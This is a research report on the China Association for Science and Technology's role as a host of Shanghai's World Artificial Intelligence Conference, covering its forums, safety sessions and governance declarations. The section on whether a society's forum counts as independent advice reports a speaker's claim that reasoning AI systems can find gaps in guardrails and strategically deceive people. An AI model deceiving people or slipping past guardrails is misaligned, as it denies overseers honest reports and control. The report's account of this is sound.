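# The China Association for Science and Technology at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

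## What CAST is, and when it became a host of the conference

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the national federation of China's scientific and engineering societies. It was formed in September 1958 by the merger of two older bodies, one for natural scientists and one for popular science. Its members include about 200 national societies, each with its own officers and programme, and provincial associations. Officially, CAST is a "people's organization", neither a ministry nor an independent charity. The Secretariat of the Communist Party leads it directly, and CAST describes its role as linking the Party and the government with people who work in science and technology. It runs academic meetings, training, prizes, professional assessments and many popular science activities.

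The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is an annual conference and trade fair that began in Shanghai in 2018. Officials, scientists and executives speak at forums, companies exhibit, and juries give awards. The 2026 conference also had demonstrations for the public and sections for start-ups and recruitment. Since 2024, a diplomatic gathering called the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance has shared the conference's dates and official title.

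The 2026 edition ran from 17 to 20 July. It had nearly 160 forums, 1,568 experts and more than 1,100 companies, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (China Daily, 2026) reported over 400,000 on-site visitors. On the eve of the opening, Li and Wang (2026) reported in *二〇二六世界人工智能大会开幕在即 全球目光再次聚焦“年轻的事业”* that the exhibition had passed 100,000 square metres for the first time. In 2018 it covered 5,000 square metres and drew 142 exhibitors, according to a review by the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021).

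### Host, organiser and guiding body

Chinese conference programmes often use three titles for the bodies involved. The host (主办) is the body that holds an event in its name. The organiser (承办) carries out the work for the host. A guiding body (指导单位) oversees or endorses an event without running it. WAIC has several hosts, and each forum within it has its own host, so a body can host the conference without hosting any of its forums.

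The AI for Materials Forum, held on the afternoon of 17 July at the 2026 conference, shows how this works. It dealt with the use of AI to find and make new materials. The programme from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) lists the academy as the host. The organisers are the University of Science and Technology of China and the academy's Institute of Automation, Shanghai Institute of Ceramics and Shanghai branch. The guiding body is the WAIC Organising Committee Office, the conference's secretariat.

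The schedule set aside ten minutes for opening remarks by leaders of the academy and of Shanghai. The organisers handled much of the rest. A professor from the University of Science and Technology of China chaired the forum, and the university's vice-president moderated the round table. The deputy director of the Institute of Automation was scheduled to launch the academy's new science model, ScienceOne 2.0. Six of the fourteen listed guests worked at one of the organising institutions. The schedule listed no slot under the Organising Committee Office's name.

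In this case the academy had a real role as host, because its own institutions were the organisers. CAST's inclusion in a longer list of hosts may not mean that it had a similar role.

### The hosts, edition by edition

For its first three editions WAIC had seven hosts, and CAST was not among them. Liu (2018), in *The Global Artificial Intelligence Academic Alliance Initiated by HIT is Established*, listed them for the opening year:

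- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planning agency
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the Shanghai municipal government

China Daily's *全球首支AI MV亮相2020世界人工智能大会云端峰会 你pick谁?* (2020) listed the same seven hosts on 10 July, during the third edition. It described the conference in general and included the themes of 2018 and 2019, so the list covers 2019 as well.

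On 8 June 2021, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The 30-day countdown to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2021* (2021) listed CAST as a host alongside the earlier seven. CAST therefore became a host between July 2020 and June 2021, and the July 2021 edition was its first in that role.

Some descriptions imply that CAST became a host earlier than it did. In August 2021, Invest in China's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference* described the event as "held annually since its first conference in 2018" and listed all eight hosts, including CAST, in the present tense. Readers would think CAST had been a host from the start, but the list, though correct for 2021, didn't apply to the three previous years.

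The list of hosts kept changing after that, and by 2024 the Chinese Academy of Engineering had dropped off it. The academy still counted itself a co-host in its *2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Held in Shanghai* (2021) and *World Artificial Intelligence Congress opens in Shanghai* (2022). The official list for 2024, in the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024), has nine hosts, including CAST, the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Education. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization's *WAIC 2024* (2024) gives the same nine. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts 2024 WAIC to champion AI Innovation, governance, talent attraction* (2024) counts nine national bodies plus the city, which is one too many and looks like a slip.

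In 2025 the conference gained a tenth host, SASAC, the commission that supervises China's central state-owned enterprises. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) includes it in the official list. For 2026, the only full list is in Yicai's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议* (2026). Yicai is a business news outlet, so its list carries less authority than a government release, and Li and Wang do not confirm the full list, since they named three ministries and Shanghai and covered the others with "and other ministries". But there is little reason to doubt Yicai's list, because it has the same ten hosts as the official list for 2025.

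| Edition | Hosts | CAST a host? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Seven: National Development and Reform Commission, Ministry of Science and Technology, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Cyberspace Administration, Academy of Sciences, Academy of Engineering, Shanghai | No | Liu |
| 2019 | The same seven | No | China Daily (general description) |
| 2020 | The same seven | No | China Daily |
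| 2021 | Eight: the seven, plus CAST | Yes | Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization |
| 2022 | Academy of Engineering confirmed; full list unconfirmed | Probably | Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| 2023 | Unconfirmed | Probably | Inference from 2021 and 2024 |
| 2024 | Nine: the eight of 2021 without the Academy of Engineering, plus the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Education | Yes | Information Office of Shanghai Municipality |
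| 2025 | Ten: the nine of 2024, plus SASAC | Yes | Information Office of Shanghai Municipality |
| 2026 | The same ten as in 2025 | Yes | Yicai |

CAST was probably also a host in 2022 and 2023, but the only evidence is that it was one in 2021 and again in 2024. It could have left and come back, though there is no sign that it did.

### Why 2021?

Nobody seems to have explained publicly why CAST became a host. The June 2021 announcement lists the eight hosts without comment. On 7 December 2020, Shanghai officials had met to conclude the 2020 edition and start work on the next. They promised innovation in "function, organization and content", according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The summary meeting of 2020 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) Cloud Summit* (2020). A new host would fit under "organization", but the commission does not mention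 CAST or any change to the hosts in its account.

Other additions to the list of hosts are easier to explain. The Foreign Ministry was added in the first year of the High-Level Meeting, and SASAC joined for an edition at which more than 30 central state-owned enterprises were due to exhibit. CAST's addition has no equally clear occasion, but some earlier history may help explain it.

CAST already had a small part in WAIC before it became a host. In April 2020 its Shanghai counterpart, the Shanghai Association for Science and Technology, invited entries for a new WAIC prize for papers by young researchers in its notice *关于推荐“世界人工智能大会青年优秀论文奖”参评论文的通知* (2020). The WAIC Organising Committee hosted the prize, the Shanghai association and a local AI industry alliance organised it, and CAST was its guiding body.

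The rules gave CAST no specific task. A review office at the Shanghai association checked the entries, an executive committee cut them to no more than twenty, and a panel of experts chose up to ten winners by secret ballot. The Shanghai Association for Science and Technology's 2023 call for papers, *关于推荐“2023世界人工智能大会青年优秀论文奖”参评论文的通知* (2023), shows that CAST kept the same title after it had become a host of the whole conference. The prize is therefore evidence of a tie between CAST and WAIC from 2020 onwards, but it can't show when CAST became a host or fill the gap in the table for 2023.

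CAST also sponsored other large meetings. In 2019 it co-sponsored the World Intelligence Congress, an AI conference in the northern city of Tianjin. In 2020 it sponsored the World Science and Technology Development Forum together with the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Engineering, which were both already hosts of WAIC. The Tianjin congress is the closer parallel to WAIC because it was also about AI. "Sponsor" in such English texts usually translates 主办, the word for host, and doesn't necessarily imply funding. Liu used "jointly sponsored" for the hosts of WAIC itself.

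CAST already backed an AI conference in Tianjin and a prize at WAIC, and it became a host of WAIC the following year. This was probably a routine step, much like joining the hosts of other conferences. That is a guess based on the order of events, which doesn't show who proposed the arrangement.

### What the title proves

None of these lists, notices and reviews mentions CAST having duties, staff or a share of the budget at the conference, or a seat on its organising committee. The people who visibly ran WAIC worked for the Shanghai city government. Chen Mingbo, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, was director of the Organising Committee Office in December 2020. Wu Jincheng, who also chaired the city's economic commission, was the office's executive deputy director by June 2021.

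In February 2022 the organisers met to review the 2021 conference, CAST's first as a host, and Wu gave the summary for the office. Donghao Lansheng, an events company, presented the plans and announced the first commercial partners for the next edition, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The summary meeting of World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2021* (2022). The commission calls Donghao Lansheng "Chief Sponsor" in its English text, though the company did an organiser's work. The account does not mention CAST.

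The text of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference office's review of the 2021 edition, published that August, does not mention CAST either. The office counted 108 forums, 1,261 speakers, 92 visiting delegations and eight matchmaking sessions for buyers, and reported that 62 institutions had entered 132 papers for the young researchers' prize. The closest the review comes to mentioning CAST is a category of speakers that included the heads of national professional societies.

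That year's conference also included a forum for presidents of academic associations. The Organising Committee Office hosted it and Tongji University organised it, according to Huang (2021), in *Tongji University organizes the AI Forum of Academic Association Presidents*, although the forum seems a natural fit for a federation of societies.

The press briefings before the 2024 and 2025 editions follow the same pattern, with CAST missing from the named speakers. In 2024 the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sent officials to answer questions alongside the Shanghai government and Donghao Lansheng, and in 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission sent someone as well. The Academy of Sciences is also missing from both years, yet it went on to host a substantial forum in 2026, so absence from a briefing is weak evidence that a host did nothing.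 The documents are also mostly publicity, and none lists the full membership of the organising committee, so a CAST official may well have sat on it.

Another Shanghai event in 2021 offers a better comparison. On 1 November, less than four months after its first WAIC as a host, CAST held the World Laureates Forum with one other host, the World Laureates Association, a body of prize-winning scientists. *第四届世界顶尖科学家论坛在上海召开* (China Center for International Science and Technology Exchange, 2021) reports that Wan Gang, then president of CAST, gave the keynote and that Xu Yanhao, its deputy Party secretary, presided over the opening. The report appeared in CAST's own journal, which was unlikely to leave out its leaders. Even so, CAST's role was much larger than at WAIC, where it was one of eight hosts and the organisers' own review records no contribution from it beyond what its member societies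 may have made.

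## Forums run by CAST and its member societies, including those on governance and safety

CAST could host or organise a WAIC forum itself, one of its member societies could do so, or an officer of a society could speak at one. A talk is very weak evidence of CAST's involvement, because senior Chinese scientists often hold several posts at once and the conference may have invited them for any of these.

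### CAST itself

A brief search for CAST's Chinese name, 中国科协, found no WAIC forum that CAST hosted or organised. It did not cover the names of CAST's leaders or departments, and the 2026 conference alone had nearly 160 forums, so the search may well have missed one.

The closest match is a forum on global AI governance on 18 July 2026, where a CAST committee has a small credit. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (I-AIIG) was the lead organiser. I-AIIG's programme, *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026), lists the CAST UN Consultative Committee on Science Diplomacy as one of six supporting organisations, alongside China Telecom, the China offices of the UN Development Programme and UNICEF, UNESCO's East Asia office, and a UN University institute in Macau.

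The science diplomacy committee is one of several that CAST has set up for its work with the UN. CAST has had consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council since 2004, according to a sister committee's exhibitor page at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, IGF (2023). In *CAST inaugurates committee to provide consultative services for UN*, CAST (2023) reported that it set up another of these committees in September 2023 to advise on cities and historical heritage, with ten of its societies as member bodies. If the science diplomacy committee works the same way, the committee credited in Shanghai also had member societies, but it's unclear which.

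It is also unclear what the support consisted of. I-AIIG's account of the day, *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), repeated the credit but identified no speaker as coming from the committee or from CAST.

### The China Computer Federation and WAIC Academic

The China Computer Federation (CCF) and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence are the societies closest to the subject of the conference. Both are very probably among the 218 national societies that Qin (2025) counted as CAST members in *ISC-CHINA*, a presentation for CAST, but confirming this would require CAST's full membership list. Two other societies with officers at WAIC, the Urban Planning Society of China and the China Civil Engineering Society, are certainly members, because CAST's 2023 announcement describes them as affiliated.

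CCF is the best example of a society helping to run part of WAIC. On 18 July 2026 the conference launched a research meeting called WAIC Academic (WAICA), in which CCF had a formal role, though WAICA's website is inconsistent about how large that role was. The "about" page lists CCF as one of three hosts, with the WAICA Committee and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The home page, *News and Announcements* (2026), lists the committee as the only host, puts CCF under "academic support", and omits the laboratory.

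The home page is probably the later version, because it has news from July 2026, while the "about" page still has a notice that details of the agenda will follow. CCF may have changed from host to supporter, or the first list may have been imprecise. In either case, "academic supporter" is the safer description.

As at most other computer science conferences, researchers submitted papers to WAICA and a programme committee decided which to accept. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, chaired it. The committee accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions, or about 20%. Authors came from 12 countries, but only eight papers came from overseas, according to CCTV News (2026), in *中国发起 面向世界 首届世界人工智能大会·学术正式亮相*.

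Accounts of the review process differ. China Daily's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026) described it as double-blind (authors and reviewers do not know each other's names) and said an AI system checked the format of papers. CCTV News presented the process as a way to fix problems with double-blind review, such as bias and uneven quality. It reported that the AI system also checked data and logic, and that committee members did all the reviewing. While authors replied to their reviews, any committee member could comment on any paper, according to CCTV.

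Both accounts could be right if the reviewers first worked anonymously and the committee opened up the papers afterwards. The reply stage lasted only three days, so it's hard to know how much difference the open comments made.

WAICA does not explain in its announcements what CCF contributed to any of this. Chen Jian, a vice-chair of CCF who also chairs the company Parallel Tech, is the only person with a CCF title on the list of speakers for the opening. Other speakers may hold CCF posts that the list omits. WAICA counts ethical governance among its subjects, but its announcements mention no session on governance or statement on safety in CCF's name.

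### Society officers as speakers

The AI Forum of Academic Association Presidents, in July 2021, drew many more society officers. The organiser was Tongji University, not a society. But the guests in Huang's account included serving officers of eleven national associations:

- presidents from automation, mathematics, information processing, command and control, image and graphics, and operations research
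- vice-presidents from artificial intelligence, urban planning, civil engineering, nonferrous metals and the internet

Former presidents of CCF and the China Simulation Federation came too.

Some of these people were also organisers. Chen Jie, who chaired the discussion and closed the forum, was president of Tongji University and a vice-president of three of the associations, including the artificial intelligence association. Gu Xianglin, who chaired the keynote speeches, was a vice-president of both the university and the civil engineering society.

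The forum was about using AI in the "digital transformation" of cities, which Shanghai had just made official policy. A vice-mayor opened by asking the experts for advice. They recommended a programme led by government and run on market lines, with wide public participation. They wanted the city to start with everyday problems such as traffic and medical care. They also asked Shanghai to guard against security risks, protect privacy while using data, and cooperate with other countries on the ethics of science and technology.

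These points are sensible but very general. Huang reports no joint statement and attributes them to "academicians and experts" as a group, so readers cannot tell which association wanted what.

The documented cases involving the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence are all of officers taking part in other bodies' events. Li Deyi, then its head, gave a keynote at the main forum in 2019 (Liao, *A Look Inside the 2019 World AI Conference's Main Forum*, 2019), before CAST became a host of the conference. In 2021 Wang Guoyin, a vice-president of the association, spoke at the opening of a WAIC branch in the northern city of Harbin, which the city government and the Harbin Institute of Technology hosted (HIT, *Harbin Branch of the 2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2021).

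### Who ran the governance and safety sessions

Universities, laboratories and specialist safety organisations ran most of the documented sessions on governance and safety. CAST and the societies discussed above are not among the known hosts and organisers, and there is no known session by a society's ethics committee.

In 2024, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, held a forum on the risks of the most advanced AI systems (Concordia AI, 2024). It held another the next year, according to its *Special Edition* (2025).

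The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research bodies, also hosted a plenary on "AI development and safety" at the 2025 conference, with four Turing Award winners present. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, led the release of a framework of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, according to a report on the security news site Secrss (2025). The framework built on voluntary commitments that an industry alliance had published in December 2024 and added clauses on international cooperation and the risks of frontier AI.

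Tsinghua held its own governance forum the following day. I-AIIG's *Forum on “Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the speeches and a new report on global governance but does not list the forum's organisers, so CAST may have been involved. One speaker, Li Meng, president of the Chinese Society for Sustainable Development and a former vice-minister of science and technology, called for AI models that are "innately good" and for better education and supervision of developers. It is unconfirmed whether the society belongs to CAST, and Li was only a speaker at the forum.

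On the conference's opening day in July 2026, the industry ministry and unnamed "relevant parties" guided the release of an international action plan on AI ethics, Xinhua (2026) reported in *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布*. The plan asks countries to apply ethical rules throughout an AI system's life and to sort risks by type and severity. Nothing indicates that CAST was one of the unnamed parties, though it could have been.

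At a Fudan University forum that day, a governance centre released several results, including an updated AI agent for ethics reviews and a 2026 index of global AI governance, as Jiang (2026), in *“人工智能全球治理与可持续发展：挑战与应对”论坛举办*, reported. Releases at the Tsinghua forum on 18 July, the one with the CAST committee among its supporters, included:

- a draft index of AI capacity, with data from 92 countries
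- a framework for the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which covers capability assessment, types of threat and policy responses
- a scheme for testing and rating the safety of AI in cars
- a report on trends in AI governance and assurance

I-AIIG named the presenters, who came from Tsinghua, the International AI Governance Association and a vehicle-testing company. CAST's committee does not appear among them.

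On 19 July, more than 20 experts at a forum on the safety of frontier AI and agents discussed how to monitor risks and what to do if an agent gets out of control. The forum produced five results, including technical tools, rules for grading risks and emergency plans, according to Wang and Gao (2026), in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*. This release would be the most useful to trace, but they give neither the titles of the results nor the forum's organiser. Their report appeared on ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, but the text came from CCTV News. Concordia AI may have organised the forum, since it held forums in earlier years, but this is only a guess.

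CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening session on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The Science Frontier Forum included a public debate on safety, which Long and Wang (2026) reported in some detail in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*.

| Session | Who ran it | CAST or a known member society? | Source |
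|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, 5 July 2024 | Concordia AI | None named | Concordia AI |
| AI Safety and Governance Forum, 2025 | Concordia AI | None named | Concordia AI |
| AI Development and Safety plenary, 26 July 2025 | CnAISDA | None named | Secrss |
| Tsinghua governance forum, 27 July 2025 | No list of organisers | Unknown | I-AIIG |
| Science Frontier Forum, 17 July 2026 | WAIC Organising Committee (host), Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (organiser), Ministry of Science and Technology (guiding body) | None named | Long and Wang |
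| Fudan governance forum, 17 July 2026 | Global AI Innovation Governance Centre and Fudan University, with Alibaba Cloud as co-organiser | None named | Jiang |
| Tsinghua governance forum, 18 July 2026 | I-AIIG, International AI Governance Association and a UN University project, with Huawei as co-organiser | A CAST committee, as a supporter | I-AIIG |
| Closed-door dialogue, 18 July 2026 | CnAISDA, with several co-hosts | None among the known co-hosts | I-AIIG |
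| Frontier AI and agent safety forum, 19 July 2026 | Not named | Unknown | Wang and Gao |

### Would a society's forum count as independent advice?

Suppose a member society did run a forum on AI safety at WAIC. Should anyone treat the result as independent expert advice?

The case for doing so is that a society isn't a department of CAST. Its members elect its officers, at least formally, though how open the elections are probably varies a lot between societies. Its standing depends on the judgement of other scientists, and peer review lets them reject weak work whoever wrote it.

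The Communist Party's Secretariat leads CAST directly, so CAST is not non-governmental in the sense that most foreign readers would assume. The profile on its own website describes it as "the bridge" between scientists and the Party and government. It also has a place in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body. Qin nonetheless called it "China's largest sci-tech NGO", and its exhibitor page at the Internet Governance Forum has similar wording. At WAIC, a member society would also be speaking at an event that ministries and the Shanghai government host.

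WAICA has a fair claim to independence in scientific judgement. Its committee rejected about four-fifths of the submissions, and an international publisher, Springer, agreed to publish the rest. This is weaker evidence of independence from the state, because peer review of research papers shows little about how free a society would be to give unwelcome policy advice. CCF's role in the reviewing is also unknown, and WAICA's supporters included Donghao Lansheng, the company that helps to run WAIC itself.

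The 2021 presidents' forum is weaker evidence of independence from the state. City officials set out the policy, asked for help with it, and heard suggestions on how to carry it out. Huang's account, which the organising university published, contains no objection to the policy, though the experts may have been blunter in the room.

Speakers at officially hosted forums can still be frank about technical problems. The WAIC Organising Committee hosted the Science Frontier Forum, with a ministry as the guiding body. Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, said at the forum that the usual method of adding patches and guardrails to a finished AI system had already failed, because a system that can reason and plan can find the gaps and deceive people strategically.

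Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) distinguished between making AI misuse punishable, making harmful behaviour technically impossible, and giving AI values so that it does not want to do harm. He said most current work had not gone beyond punishment.

Speakers also disagreed about open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, favoured openness in principle but accepted that some knowledge is dangerous to spread. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge University wanted developers to remove the most dangerous pandemic-related material from training data, and cloud companies to check users' identities before giving them access to risky capabilities. Long and Wang reported no remarks criticising a particular government's policy.

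A society's forum at WAIC would probably be much the same. Its technical warnings would deserve serious attention, but the absence of comment on Chinese policy would prove very little. A society would show its independence more clearly by choosing its own topic and speakers and then publishing advice that officials had not asked for or did not like. No member society is known to have run a governance or safety session at WAIC, so none of the documented sessions meets that test.

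## Shanghai's AI governance declarations and CAST's connection to them

Since 2024 the conference has produced a series of documents on how the world should govern AI. CAST is a host of the conference, but there's little evidence that it helped write these documents.

The series began in the same year as the High-Level Meeting. In 2026 about 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the meeting, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech, his first at WAIC. Guests also included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. China Daily reported that Chen Jie, a vice-mayor of Shanghai (not the Tongji University president of the same name), called the 2026 conference China's "first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector". However, Shanghai had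 already held the High-Level Meeting twice.

### The Shanghai Declaration, July 2024

Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance at the 2024 opening ceremony, according to Concordia AI. The full text is in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). The declaration's sentences begin "we agree" or "we advocate", but it does not define "we" and lists no signatories or drafters.

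This has led to some confusion. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) says that "signatories" agreed to the declaration's aims, though the declaration has no signatories. *China's ambitions for global AI governance* (Roberts, 2024) attributes it to Shanghai's government, which fits with the city's Party secretary announcing it. The central government was probably involved too, since the declaration deals with foreign policy and the Foreign Ministry also published it.

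The section on safety starts with data security and privacy. It then calls for AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace, with humans making and supervising decisions. It also calls on countries to set up testing based on levels of risk, along with ethical reviews of science and technology. Other passages cover hacking, disinformation and terrorism, and ethical guidelines with broad international support.

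The declaration is not binding. It has no deadlines, no penalties and no body to check progress, and it leaves countries to write laws that suit their own conditions. Roberts called it a short document without much detail that carries little significance when read alone.

The text does not mention CAST. The closest references are an invitation to research institutes and "social organizations" to help develop AI governance, and an appeal to "sci-tech communities" in the last paragraph. In China, "social organizations" normally include registered professional societies, so the term probably covers CAST's members, along with very many other bodies.

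One part of the declaration does resemble CAST's work. It includes a commitment to popularise knowledge of AI and raise public awareness of safety, and popular science is one of CAST's main jobs. But many governments would include public education in such a declaration without advice from a scientific federation.

### The Action Plan, July 2025

The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out on 26 July 2025. According to the introduction to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the conference and the High-Level Meeting published it. Liu Dian's opinion article *A new paradigm* (2025) described the plan as "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the plan names no partners.

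It has thirteen points and goes further on safety than the declaration. It asks for timely risk assessments, different rules for different types and levels of risk, and a system for testing AI. It also asks governments to share information about threats and prepare for emergencies, and calls for more research into making AI interpretable, which means that people can understand how a system reaches its results. Another point encourages countries that lead in AI to help others, for example through joint laboratories and platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments.

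The plan gives researchers a somewhat clearer role than the declaration does. It encourages think tanks and international forums to set up platforms where researchers, developers and government departments can keep talking to each other. It relies on industry and international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization for technical standards. It does not mention CAST or professional societies by name.

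Like the declaration, the plan is voluntary. Most of its points begin with "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage", and no country accepts a specific duty.

The more lasting result of the 2025 conference was Premier Li Qiang's proposal for a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. He made the proposal in the keynote speech, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

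### The WAICO agreement, July 2026

A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The other signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and Caixin Global (2026) noted that it operates outside the UN system.

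This document is a treaty, so it creates obligations, though mostly about running the organisation. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, summarises its main articles. Article 2 lists WAICO's purposes, including wider access to AI and joint action on its risks. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions, such as aligning governance rules and technical standards, helping countries build AI capacity, and encouraging open-source work. Members pay annual contributions and must give at least a year's notice to leave. Magliveras describes no safety rule that a member's AI companies would have to follow.

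A Council of member states makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach a consensus. If it can't reach one, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, a decision needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives 13, which is too low. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO could start with three members and a quorum of two. Magliveras warned that one vote could then be enough, which seems possible only if the other member present abstained.

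The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved ratification of the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, Yicai reported. At that point, the agreement needed two more ratifications to take effect. Seven of the newer founding members, including Brunei, Iran and Vietnam, had signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026).

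Magliveras mentions neither CAST nor scientific societies in this account of the treaty. The treaty itself could still mention them in passing, but governments sign it and sit on its Council. The Council can create subsidiary bodies and accept money from companies, individuals and other entities, so scientific societies may have a role later.

### The other documents of 2026

Three further documents came out of the 2026 conference. The first was a plan on AI cooperation and development, which the National Development and Reform Commission and other government departments issued, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). It covers eight areas, including data, computing power, training and ethics. The second was the industry ministry's plan on AI ethics.

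The third was a Chair's Statement with fifteen points, which Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* reproduces in full. Much of it repeats the Action Plan, but some of the safety content is new. It warns that the most advanced AI could threaten critical infrastructure such as electricity and finance, and it asks leading companies to put guardrails on their models. It also says that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, that their actions should be traceable, and that AI must always remain under human control.

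The statement doesn't name CAST either. It refers to the scholars and researchers who attended and calls for "research-grounded" innovation, but gives scientific societies no particular task.

### Did CAST help to make them?

One argument is that CAST shares responsibility for the declarations because it is a host of the conference that issued them.

If the declarations were issued on behalf of the conference as a whole, they can perhaps be attributed to all its hosts. The documents give this reading some support. The Foreign Ministry credited the 2025 conference with publishing the Action Plan, and the Chair's Statement records what "the Conference" noted, recognised and stressed.

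Hosting a conference doesn't show that an organization helped write the text issued there. In diplomacy, a chair's statement is usually the chair's own summary of a meeting, and those attending don't have to approve every line. Even the participating governments may not have agreed to the wording, so there is little reason to treat a host with no known part in the drafting as an author.

Senior political figures presented the documents and proposals: Chen Jining in 2024, Li Qiang in 2025, and Xi and Wang Yi in 2026. At the press conference in July 2026, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI set out the governance aims. CAST is not known to have had a part in any of these presentations.

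The announcements of the 2026 plans credit two WAIC hosts, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry, each for its own plan. So a host can help to make a document, and it can expect public credit when it plays a leading part. The announcements don't credit CAST. It might be among the unnamed parties behind the ethics plan, but it is less likely to be one of the "other government departments" behind the cooperation plan, because it isn't a government department.

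The timing also suggests that CAST was not behind the conference's focus on governance. According to Roberts, the 2024 conference was the first to put global AI governance at the centre, but CAST had already been a host in 2021. The obvious changes in 2024 were that the High-Level Meeting began and the Foreign Ministry became a host.

The ideas also seem to come from existing foreign policy. Cai wrote in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024) that the Shanghai Declaration was meant to extend the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had proposed in 2023. Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the same initiative.

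CAST could still have had a role. The drafters of the declaration and the Action Plan are unknown, and Chinese agencies often send each other drafts for comment, so CAST may well have received one. But commenting on a draft would be a much smaller contribution than writing it, and there is no direct evidence that CAST did either.

### Could the societies have supplied ideas?

CAST's member societies may have influenced the documents indirectly, through what their officers said at forums. This weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test.

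The 2024 declaration closely parallels the 2021 forum of association presidents in its advice on security, privacy and international cooperation on ethics, for example. This overlap is weak evidence of a connection, because almost anyone writing about AI governance would cover those topics.

Similar wording would be stronger evidence of a society's influence if it were more distinctive. The declaration, the Action Plan, the Chair's Statement and the ethics plan all include the idea of sorting AI by level of risk, for example. The simplest explanation is that officials reused language from earlier government texts. Showing a society's influence would require finding an unusual phrase or proposal that the society published before it appeared in any government document.

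Other kinds of evidence would be more direct:

- a list of drafters that includes an officer acting for a society
- a government document that cites a society's report
- a record of officials asking a society for advice on a draft
- an annual report in which CAST or a society describes its contribution

The last of these would need some caution, since organisations tend to overstate their own influence, but it would still be better than what exists now.

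Scientists also publish their own statements around the conference. Concordia AI described WAIC in 2025 as a hub for workshops, policy dialogues and side events. A statement from one of these events belongs to the people who signed it or the body that issued it, even if diplomats met in Shanghai on the same day. A society that signed one would be expressing its own views on AI, but would not become an author of the government's documents.

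Perhaps the societies' reputation mattered more than their ideas. A conference with a scientific federation among its hosts may look less like a purely government event. If that was the aim, it's hard to see much effect on outside readers. Thome and Magliveras do not mention CAST in their assessments, and Thome cites a congratulatory letter from Xi as the sign of central backing for the first conference.

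### Cooperation or a bid for influence?

Chinese officials present the documents as an effort to give poorer countries a fair share of AI and a say in its rules. Xi described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South. Guterres told the conference that a few countries or companies should not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

Some participants from developing countries made similar points. Minette Libom Li Likeng, Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications, said that global governance must not marginalise developing countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). Sri Lanka's deputy minister of digital economy, Eranga Weeraratne, wanted governance to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. These remarks support the stated goals, but they don't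 show whether an organisation led by China is the best way to reach them.

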